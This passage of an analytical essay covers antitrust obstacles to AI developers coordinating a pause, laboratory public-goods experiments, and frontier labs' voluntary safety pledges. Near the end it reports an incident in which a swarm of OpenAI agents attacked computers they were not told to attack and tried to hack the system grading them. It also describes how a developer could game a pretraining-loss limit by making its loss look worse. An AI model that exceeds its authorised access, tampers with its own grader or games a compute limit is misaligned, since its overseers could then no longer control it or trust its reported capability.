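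Developers would have difficulty proving the benefit of a pause. A pause that cost European users €5 billion would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of a €1 trillion disaster by half a percentage point, but nobody can currently verify a change that small. ACM's objection to the coal agreement might also apply, because developers outside the pause could build the same models a few months later. Even the most important developers might then be unable to show that pausing had made anyone safer.

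### Parallel pledges

A company can lawfully decide on its own to slow down, even if its rivals independently make the same decision at the same time. In 2007, in a case about telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone isn't enough to support a claim of conspiracy. Judges therefore have to distinguish agreements from independent decisions, much as researchers have to separate reciprocity from shared pressure.

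A conditional commitment, which binds a firm to restraint only while named rivals show the same restraint, is riskier. In 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had adopted terms a cinema chain demanded in a letter to all of them. The letter listed every recipient, so each distributor knew the others had received the same proposal.

A company can face antitrust action for offering to hold back if a competitor does the same, even if nobody accepts the offer. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which produced newspaper advertising inserts, told analysts on a public call how the company would stop a price war if its rival did too. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A promise to pause a dangerous project is very different from a promise to stop cutting prices, but in both cases a competitor learns what it has to do in return.

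Four consumers are now using this kind of argument against AI developers. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), which proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. It acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded favorably the same day, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

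Six days later the consumers sued all four companies on behalf of paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and that their complaint contains no leaked emails or secret meetings. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations, and the consumers cite this request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. As evidence of intent, they cite the reply from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting the work.

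The case is a warning to companies, but its claims are so far only allegations. Companies can agree that the industry should slow down without agreeing to delay a particular model, and the replies might not commit anyone to anything. OpenAI's policy chief admitted that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, which may matter more. A court would need to know whether the companies had discussed how to test models or when to release them.

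Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself. Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators looks safe on that view, since it didn't depend on what rivals did. But a company that bases its decision on what its rivals do needs to find out whether they will do their share, and antitrust law discourages the most direct ways of doing so.

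### Standards bodies and government orders

Developers could write some of their restraint into a common standard. They could agree, with help from outsiders, on a rule that every model must pass certain tests before release, and a company that passed quickly could go ahead. But a rule that nobody may train a larger model until next January would be an output limit, whichever organization published it. Even a testing standard could delay rivals unfairly if the largest developers based it on their own methods. The EU's safe harbor would do little for developers if their combined market share were above 20% and the standard also noticeably reduced quality or raised prices.

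A government order avoids most of these problems. As Felstead points out, companies that stop development because a statute requires it aren't conspiring. They can also lobby for such a law together, since US antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government, and the consumers suing the AI companies say they don't object to joint lobbying. Official encouragement offers much less protection, as the truck makers discovered. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, so it would be a weak defense for a private agreement to stop training models.

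By November, Amodei was calling for a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei 2026). If Congress passed such a law, developers would no longer need to trust one another's promises, but someone would still have to check that they obeyed it.

### Proposals for an exemption

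The most direct proposal is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced. It would let companies share information about serious AI security risks and agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI. The risks it covers include weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control.

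Companies that wanted to agree on a delay would first have to notify the Justice Department of the risk and the proposed restriction, but they would not need its approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith to reduce the risk and had no other substantial purpose. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase AI security risks overall, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

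These conditions would make the exemption hard to abuse but also hard to rely on. A developer that is behind schedule gains commercially if its rivals pause, and a plaintiff could argue that this gain was part of its purpose in agreeing to the pause. The developer wouldn't know whether the exemption protected it until a court had examined its motives. The companies' notices would also be secret, so customers and smaller competitors might not find out about a pause until it had begun.

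Official guidance would be a smaller step. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The old guidelines generally presumed that a collaboration was legal if its members held no more than 20% of the market, a rule that ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) defends. Restoring that rule would do little for a pause, because it didn't apply to agreements that were illegal per se and a useful pause would have to cover most of the leading developers. Felstead suggested in Lawfare in March that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of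 reason.

Supporters of a change argue that uncertainty prevents even harmless cooperation. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say in private that company lawyers are a central reason they don't collaborate more on security. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models already available to the public. Testing unreleased models would have been more useful for preventing harm, but it could have revealed what each company planned to sell. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a company might have kept its unreleased models to itself for commercial reasons, and antitrust law is a convenient excuse for refusing to help a rival.

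The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of sharing test methods or information about attacks, but much less clear for an agreement to delay a model.

Opponents suspect that the AI companies seeking an antitrust exemption want protection from competition. New rules could keep smaller companies out, while an exemption could let the large ones cooperate. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later described the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption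 Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls it a ruse.

Officials haven't ruled out every kind of cooperation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official wanted to know more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One expert said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that if agencies accepted safety as a reason to restrict competition, they would soon hear many other social and economic reasons.

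A review letter would suit joint testing, where the companies can describe exactly what they will share. It would be less useful for a pause, because state attorneys general and customers could still sue. An exemption could stop those lawsuits, but it would also protect companies that used safety as a pretext, as the American carmakers allegedly did with their shared patents. The Schiff-Banks bill is meant to exclude such companies by making them prove their purpose, but a court could judge that only after the pause had affected customers.

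## How industry programs differ from laboratory public-goods games

Players in the token game can match one another's contributions without breaking antitrust law. They also differ from firms in other ways, some of which could make firms more likely to reciprocate and others less likely. The table compares the standard game with the industry programs, using Climate Challenge as the example of a climate program and the banking alliance as the example of a finance alliance.

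| | Players | Do others see effort? | Who chooses to belong? | Outside threat | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token game | 4 | Group total after each round | Nobody; the experimenter assigns groups | None | One person, with their own earnings |
| Responsible Care | About 180 companies at first | Toxic releases are public; self-assessments only until 2005 | Company, but the trade association requires it | Public distrust after Bhopal | Company |
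| INPO | 26 chief executives in 2011 | Yes, through inspections and grades | Utility, though all belong | Regulator can close a plant | Utility |
| 33/50 | 1,294 companies | Toxic releases are public | Company | No specific rule | Company, sometimes a plant |
| Climate Challenge | 124 agreements | Members' own reports | Utility | Possible cap on emissions | Utility |
| Dutch chemical covenant | 103 companies | Licensing authorities check each company | Company | New rules; stricter licensing for outsiders | Company, with officials' approval |
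| Japan's Keidanren plan | 34 industries | Industry averages only | Industry association | Weak | Industry association |
| Banking alliance | 144 banks in 2024 | Members' own reports | Bank | American politicians opposed membership | Bank |

None of the programs is much like the standard game. A firm's effort was most visible to others in INPO and the Dutch covenant, but in both a regulator could also act against an individual firm, so their results can't show whether visibility or the regulator mattered more. Experimenters can change one feature at a time, and they have tested several of the differences in the table.

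### Decisions by teams and delegates

In most games, teams act more in line with self-interest than individuals do. Auerswald, Schmidt and colleagues therefore expected teams to contribute less. For *Teams Punish Less* (2013), they had 280 students in Mannheim play the token game for ten rounds, either alone or in teams of three that had to agree on one contribution. Each team member received the team's full payoff, so members had the same incentives as students playing alone.

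Teams gave an average of 9.37 tokens out of 20, compared with 7.56 for individuals. In a further ten rounds, players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Teams then gave 15.60 tokens and individuals 14.89, but teams spent half as much as individuals on punishment.

In Sauermann (2014), groups that decided by majority gave about as much as individuals, while those that needed unanimity gave significantly less, whereas in Mannheim the unanimous teams had given the most. The effect of deciding together seems to depend on details that nobody has yet identified.

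Average contributions also don't show whether teams reciprocate. Morone and Temerario (2016), in *Are dyads conditionally cooperative?*, repeated the 2001 contribution-table experiment with 32 pairs of students in Bari and found that some pairs did reciprocate, although no pair matched the others' contributions exactly. Eleven pairs (34%) were conditional cooperators, compared with half of the individuals in Zurich, and six (19%) were free riders, compared with 30%. With so few pairs, both differences could easily be due to chance.

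Players in a standard public-goods game decide for themselves, but a chief executive decides on behalf of others, as delegates did in an experiment by Iris (2015). The delegates contributed for their teams in a game where everyone risked a loss if total contributions fell below a threshold. They gave slightly less than people deciding for themselves, and less still when their two teammates could send suggestions, because they tended to follow the lower one. An executive who hears from several large shareholders might also follow the lowest request, although the delegates split their earnings equally with their teammates and executives don't do so with shareholders.

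Teams may be better than individuals at setting penalties. In *The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices* (Kamei and Tabero, 2022), players voted on formal sanctions, and teams chose penalties large enough to deter free riding much more often than individuals did.

### Agreements that need a minimum number of members

In Dawson and Segerson's model of covenants, just enough firms join to make the agreement worthwhile, and the rest free ride. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, tested a similar prediction with students in groups of ten. Each student chose whether to join an agreement to produce one unit of a good. A unit cost its producer 7 experimental dollars and paid 3 to everyone in the group. If $s$ members produced, the earnings were

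$$\pi_{\text{member}} = 8 + 3s - 7, \qquad \pi_{\text{outsider}} = 8 + 3s$$

If the agreement failed, everyone earned 8. The experimenters set the minimum membership at three because that is the smallest group whose members earn more with the agreement (10 each) than without it. Players couldn't talk, but a screen showed how many others had already joined. The groups changed after every round.

In other versions the cost to each member was 15.08, which raised the minimum size of a worthwhile agreement to six members. The extra 8.08 represented the cost of an inspector. In two of these versions members could break their promise, but they faced an 80% chance of an audit and a fine of 6 if caught.

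| Version | Members required | Rounds in which an agreement formed | Average members when it formed | Members who kept their promise | Average units produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost, automatic compliance | 3 | 96% | 4.26 | All | 4.10 |
| High cost, automatic compliance | 6 | 62% | 6.19 | All | 3.81 |
| High cost, members could cheat | 6 | 54% | 6.68 | 68% | 2.46 |
| High cost, members could cheat | 10 | 88% | 10 | 71% | 6.31 |

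The low-cost agreements had an average of 1.26 more members than they needed. As in the covenant model, the surplus members could be conditional cooperators, but some may have joined only because they clicked at the same moment as someone else. Joining unnecessarily also cost a player only 4. In the high-cost version with automatic compliance, it cost 12.08 and the surplus almost vanished, so if these players were reciprocating, few of them would pay much to do it.

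Nearly a third of members cheated when cheating was possible and the minimum was six. Cheating saved 4 but led to an average of 4.80 in fines, so the expected loss was only 0.80, or about 8 US cents. A larger fine would probably have deterred more members.

Requiring all ten players to join worked best, even though one refusal was enough to block the agreement. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that players had stayed out of the smaller agreements partly to stop others from free riding. In the high-cost version with automatic compliance, outsiders earned about 26 when an agreement formed, while members earned about 12. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, a later experiment by McEvoy, supports this explanation. Players voted on how many members to require. Agreements did very well when the best outcome needed everyone to join, but players often deliberately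 blocked profitable agreements that would have left some players outside.

An industry program that lets firms stay out could therefore fail even when its members would gain from it. VNCI, the Dutch chemical association, had a similar worry when it insisted that at least 80% of its members sign.

People who contribute nothing may still object when others break their promises. When McEvoy (2012) let players pay to punish one another, outsiders were as likely as members to punish a member who didn't comply. Players apparently judged members by what they had promised, a standard that didn't apply to outsiders.

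### A regulator who acts if the group misses its target

Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2006), in *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution*, added a regulatory threat. Groups of six students at Cornell played the owners of farms that polluted the same water. Without regulation, each farm would emit 20 units, or 120 for the group. The target was 72 for the group, or 12 each. A group that met the target paid nothing, but one that missed it was taxed for the next three rounds and then got another chance.

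Under the mild tax, each player paid 2,500 tokens for every unit the group emitted above 66. Under the heavy tax, the charge started at 50 units. In a third version, the starting point fell by one unit for each unit by which the group had missed its target. Four groups played each version for 18 rounds.

| Threat | Could players talk? | Rounds in which each group met the target voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
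| Mild tax | No | 6, 0, 0, 0 |
| Heavy tax | No | 18, 5, 0, 0 |
| Tax that grew with the miss | No | 14, 0, 0, 0 |
| Heavy tax | Yes | 18, 18, 18, 14 |

The counts exaggerate the differences somewhat, because a group that missed the target spent the next three rounds under the tax and had no chance to meet it voluntarily. Even so, only four of the 12 groups that couldn't talk ever met the target.

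Groups failed even though most players were willing to do their share. In the first round with the heavy tax and no talking, 21 of the 24 players emitted 12 units or less. But if each player has a 21 in 24 chance of doing their share, all six members of a group will do so only 45% of the time. Otherwise, the group misses its target unless someone makes up the shortfall. Players who saw their group miss had reason to expect another miss, and under both the mild and heavy taxes they emitted more in later voluntary rounds.

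This looks like the decline in the token game but doesn't require reciprocity. Under the mild or heavy tax, even a selfish player should cut emissions if the others' cuts make the target reachable, and avoid the expense if they don't. So declining effort in an industry under threat is weaker evidence of conditional cooperation than it would be in the standard game.

The third version was designed to remove this problem by making each unit cut reduce the later tax even if the group missed the target, but only one of its four groups ever met it. Letting players talk helped far more. They got up to five minutes before every fifth round, and couldn't make threats or arrange payments to one another. Groups that talked missed the target only once, because a player typed the wrong number. In *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010) also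 concluded that communication and the severity of the tax were critical.

Each version of the experiment had only four groups, but the effect of talking is too large to dismiss. Firms can already talk through trade associations, so experiments that forbid conversation may understate how much an industry can cooperate. However, antitrust law limits what firms can say to each other, as the German carmakers' case shows.

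### Forest users in Ethiopia

The best evidence that reciprocity in laboratory games predicts behavior outside them comes from the Bale region of Ethiopia, where herders depend on the forest for their livelihood. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 groups of forest users. They used a public-goods game to measure the share of conditional cooperators in each group and a survey to measure how much members monitored the forest at their own expense, then compared both with the condition of the forest.

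Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, and monitoring was a key way those members enforced cooperation. A forest user who catches someone breaking the rules can deal with that person and keep protecting the forest, whereas a player in the basic token game can respond to free riders only by giving less.

The result is a correlation, so a healthy forest might have made people more cooperative rather than the other way round. *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management* tries to account for how groups formed and how they differed beforehand. It finds that forests did best where groups had both formal rules on forest use and cooperative values.

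Reciprocity measured in the laboratory doesn't predict success in every setting. In *Teamwork revisited*, a study of students who worked in teams, conditional cooperators and their partners did no better than others, and free riders got better exam results. This finding can be consistent with the one about forests, because a group shares its forest but each student gets an individual exam result.

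Forest users can often see one another's conduct more easily than firms can. Janssen, Lee and Tyson describe communal forests where people cut an agreed number of trees on a set date, so anyone who cuts on another day is clearly breaking the rule. They also cite experiments in which communication worked less well when resource users had less information. To judge its rivals' conduct, a chemical company usually has to rely on self-reports, auditors, or emissions figures that also depend on output.

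The Ethiopian herders also use the forest they protect, and they spend their own time watching it. A company's managers spend shareholders' money, often to protect people who are neither shareholders nor customers, and a rival that spends less can take the company's business. INPO is the industry program closest to the Ethiopian arrangement because it uses peer inspections and its members at first competed little with one another.

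### Whether competition removes reciprocity

Firms may still reciprocate because people run them, and some of those people are presumably conditional cooperators. The experiments with pairs and teams give this argument some support. So do the meetings at which chemical executives pressed lagging peers and nuclear executives explained bad grades, although those executives also had commercial reasons to care.

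The opposing view is that competition and duties to shareholders leave such people little room to act on their feelings. Suppose two firms of the same size reinvest their profits and would each grow by 5% a year, but keeping a pledge lowers growth to 3%. If only one keeps the pledge, the other will be 47% larger after 20 years. Long before then, investors might well replace the management of the firm that keeps the pledge.

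But a conditional cooperator wouldn't keep contributing for 20 years while a rival shirked. If it discovered the shirking after two years and stopped contributing, the rival would be only about 4% larger, compared with 21% if the shirking stayed hidden for ten years. Competition therefore hurts firms that contribute unconditionally much more than firms that reciprocate, as long as the reciprocating firms can quickly see what their rivals are doing.

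Duties to shareholders probably constrain executives less than they seem to. An executive can usually defend a modest contribution as protection against accidents, bad publicity or new rules. This leaves room for reciprocity but also makes it hard to detect, because an executive who wants to contribute a fair share will give the board the same reasons as one who cares only about profit.

The laboratory evidence is inconclusive because none of these teams had outside shareholders or could lose customers to another team. A more direct test would compare family-owned and publicly traded companies in the same program after members learned that their rivals were shirking. If duties to shareholders suppress reciprocity, the family-owned companies should reduce their effort more than the publicly traded ones. Without such a test, it seems reasonable to expect reciprocity mainly where contributing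 costs little relative to profits, such as by sharing lessons from an accident, and much less where it means giving up a product or a large share of sales.

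## Voluntary safety commitments by frontier AI developers

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have signed a series of joint pledges, mostly to test their models and report what they find. Keeping these pledges is a small burden compared with delaying a model. Several companies have made more demanding promises in their own safety policies, and these, unlike the joint pledges, depend on what rivals do.

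### Who signed what

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and to guard model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a model. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation dealt with the same issues.

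In May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. It would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, describes the frameworks as guidelines in which developers name dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

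| Pledge | Date | Companies | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; nine more by July 2024 | Testing, security, public reporting |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu; four more later | A published framework; no model with intolerable risks |
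| White House accord | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | Nine or ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI | Disclosure of risks, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting |

The official lists of signatories to the Paris Call differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments and nine companies. The Canadian list, as reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, has six governments and ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Neither list includes Google, Meta, xAI, or the American or Chinese government.

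Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to build mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training. They agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

Google, Meta and xAI didn't sign in Paris, but all three had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), so they aren't against signing pledges in general. They may have seen more value in pleasing their own government, or disliked the terms in Paris. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris without these three main rivals, so they weren't waiting for everyone else, though signing committed them to little.

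### Clauses that depend on rivals

None of the four joint pledges makes one company's duties depend on another's conduct, but some of the companies' own safety frameworks do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm.

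The clause makes sense even for a company with no interest in reciprocity or fairness. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon and 90 of them can get it from a rival's unprotected model. OpenAI's safeguards could then stop at most ten, so the company might decide they weren't worth the cost. A conditional cooperator would also do more when its rivals did more, but OpenAI did not promise to strengthen its safeguards if its rivals strengthened theirs.

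Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter until February 2026. The company had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, although a footnote added in 2024 let it lower those safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

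In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It separately listed the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. According to Time, it also promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it both led the AI race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

Few companies in any of the industry programs have described conditional cooperation as openly as Anthropic, which promised restraint, saw that its rivals hadn't made the same promise, and withdrew its own. But a company that found its promise too burdensome would also have reason to give that explanation. The evidence for conditional cooperation would be stronger if rivals adopted firm commitments to pause and Anthropic then restored its own.

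Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework has a broader condition. The company's use of the measures it describes "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The reasoning is clearest for security, because guarding one company's model does little good if a thief can steal an equivalent one from another company. Meta's 2025 framework has a similar effect because it places a model in the highest risk category only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once a rival's model can do the same damage, Meta's may no longer qualify.

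These clauses are not conditional commitments in the strict sense, because they don't specify the rivals or what those rivals would have to do. A competitor couldn't tell from the documents how much restraint it would have to show for Anthropic or Google to show restraint in return.

### How well companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 signers on what they had disclosed. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

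The first seven companies to sign averaged roughly 70%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged roughly 45%. This resembles the pattern in Climate Challenge, but the two groups here are in different businesses. Most of the first seven were building frontier models, while the second group included Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, which had less to test and report.

The scores also measure what companies disclose rather than what they do. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero. A high score does not guarantee safety either. OpenAI scored high, and its agents later caused the industry's best-known accident.

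*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older hazardous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, released ratings in July 2025 that gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and OpenAI had published the first frameworks, in 2023, so early movers again scored higher. But Google DeepMind published its framework nine months before Meta did and scored slightly lower. A company could also score low because its framework is unambitious, even if it follows that framework fully.

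Employees of rival companies have sometimes applied pressure too. When xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized it, and xAI published a report the next month. xAI may have planned to do so anyway, but the criticism resembles the pressure that chemical executives put on lagging companies at meetings.

### What the public and rivals can see

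The Toxics Release Inventory let researchers check chemical companies' promises because the law required members and non-members to report the same chemicals in the same units. AI has no equivalent. The nearest attempt is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes three public measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic also published a snapshot of its own figures.

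That is useful information about one company, but a rival that counted AI's share differently could report half as much for the same work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even for outside specialists.

Outside inspection helps the public more than it helps rivals. The nonprofit METR got extensive access to evidence inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". INPO, by contrast, shows chief executives one another's grades and shows the public almost nothing. A developer that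 wants to match its rivals' restraint needs the kind of information that INPO gives its members, but competition gives AI companies a strong reason to withhold it.

### A limit that rivals could check

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure that rivals might be able to compare. Developers would not cross these limits until researchers had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

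Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t$$

A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Better predictions lower the loss, so a limit on capability would mean the loss could not fall below some value.

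Loss per token is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same document, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.71. The second would seem much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would fix this if the companies tested their models on the same text.

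Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. His main objection is that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

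The limit could therefore push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

A company could also deliberately make its loss look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model could surely be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and the company trains its model to give each of those tokens a probability of one in a trillion. That would add about 0.14 to the loss (27.6 divided by 200), so a model at 0.69 would register 0.83 while being nearly as useful as before. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing,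 and would include it among other measures.

The exchange is a small case of reciprocity. OpenAI published its loss curve, a kind of data developers rarely share, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" by publishing Anthropic's. This shows that the two companies will match each other's disclosures when doing so requires little sacrifice. It is much weaker evidence that they would match each other's restraint, because neither gave up a product or delayed a model.

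### Weak threats in Washington, stronger ones elsewhere

Utilities joined Climate Challenge when the White House was considering a cap on emissions, but AI companies signed the September 2026 accord with a president who promised the same day never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. The vice president also said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense, but sets no date or test for doing so.

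The threat of regulation is more credible outside Washington. California already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and EU law requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks from those models. These laws make some of the earlier voluntary pledges compulsory, so a company that still publishes a framework in 2026 may be doing so only because the law requires it.

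Some developers join pledges for reasons other than avoiding regulation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He adds that states should remain free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports both positions. A conditional cooperator would want such a law because it would oblige rivals to do their share, but so would a company that had already paid for these measures and wanted its competitors to bear the same costs.

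### Whether one accident hurts everyone

An accident at OpenAI changed the debate in 2026. A swarm of the company's agents attacked computers they hadn't been told to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if this had happened to it, and acknowledged that similar but less serious incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

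Politicians seem to have treated the problem as industry-wide. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) links the accord to public pressure after a series of such reports, including one about an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website during testing. OpenAI and five other companies signed the accord. To that extent, each developer is exposed to the others' failures, as the nuclear utilities were.

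Businesses can change AI suppliers fairly easily, whereas households couldn't switch to a different nuclear operator after Three Mile Island. If an accident cost one AI developer $5 billion in sales and a rival picked up $2 billion of that, the rival would gain unless the resulting rules and public distrust cost it more than $2 billion. Barnett and King measured this balance for chemicals, but nobody seems to have done so for AI. A company that markets itself as the safe choice has the most to gain from a rival's accident, as long as customers believe it is safer.

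That possibility gives companies a reason to compete on safety even without reciprocity. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, this is a peer effect that works through hiring. Mowshowitz likes the method but worries that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic will exaggerate how much they care about the practice.

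### Proposals for an inspection body

The Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance and helps its members share information but, unlike INPO, doesn't inspect or grade them. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators is closer to INPO's approach. Each developer would give outside specialists, such as those at METR, the same kind of continuing access that employees have. The specialists could then check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and had begun working with evaluators by November. But its plan for slowing development depends on coordination with other companies.

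The White House accord also provides for outside auditors, but each company's auditors would report to a committee of its board. Trump suggested that about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise". If that group saw all six companies' audits, it could compare them, which no single board can do.

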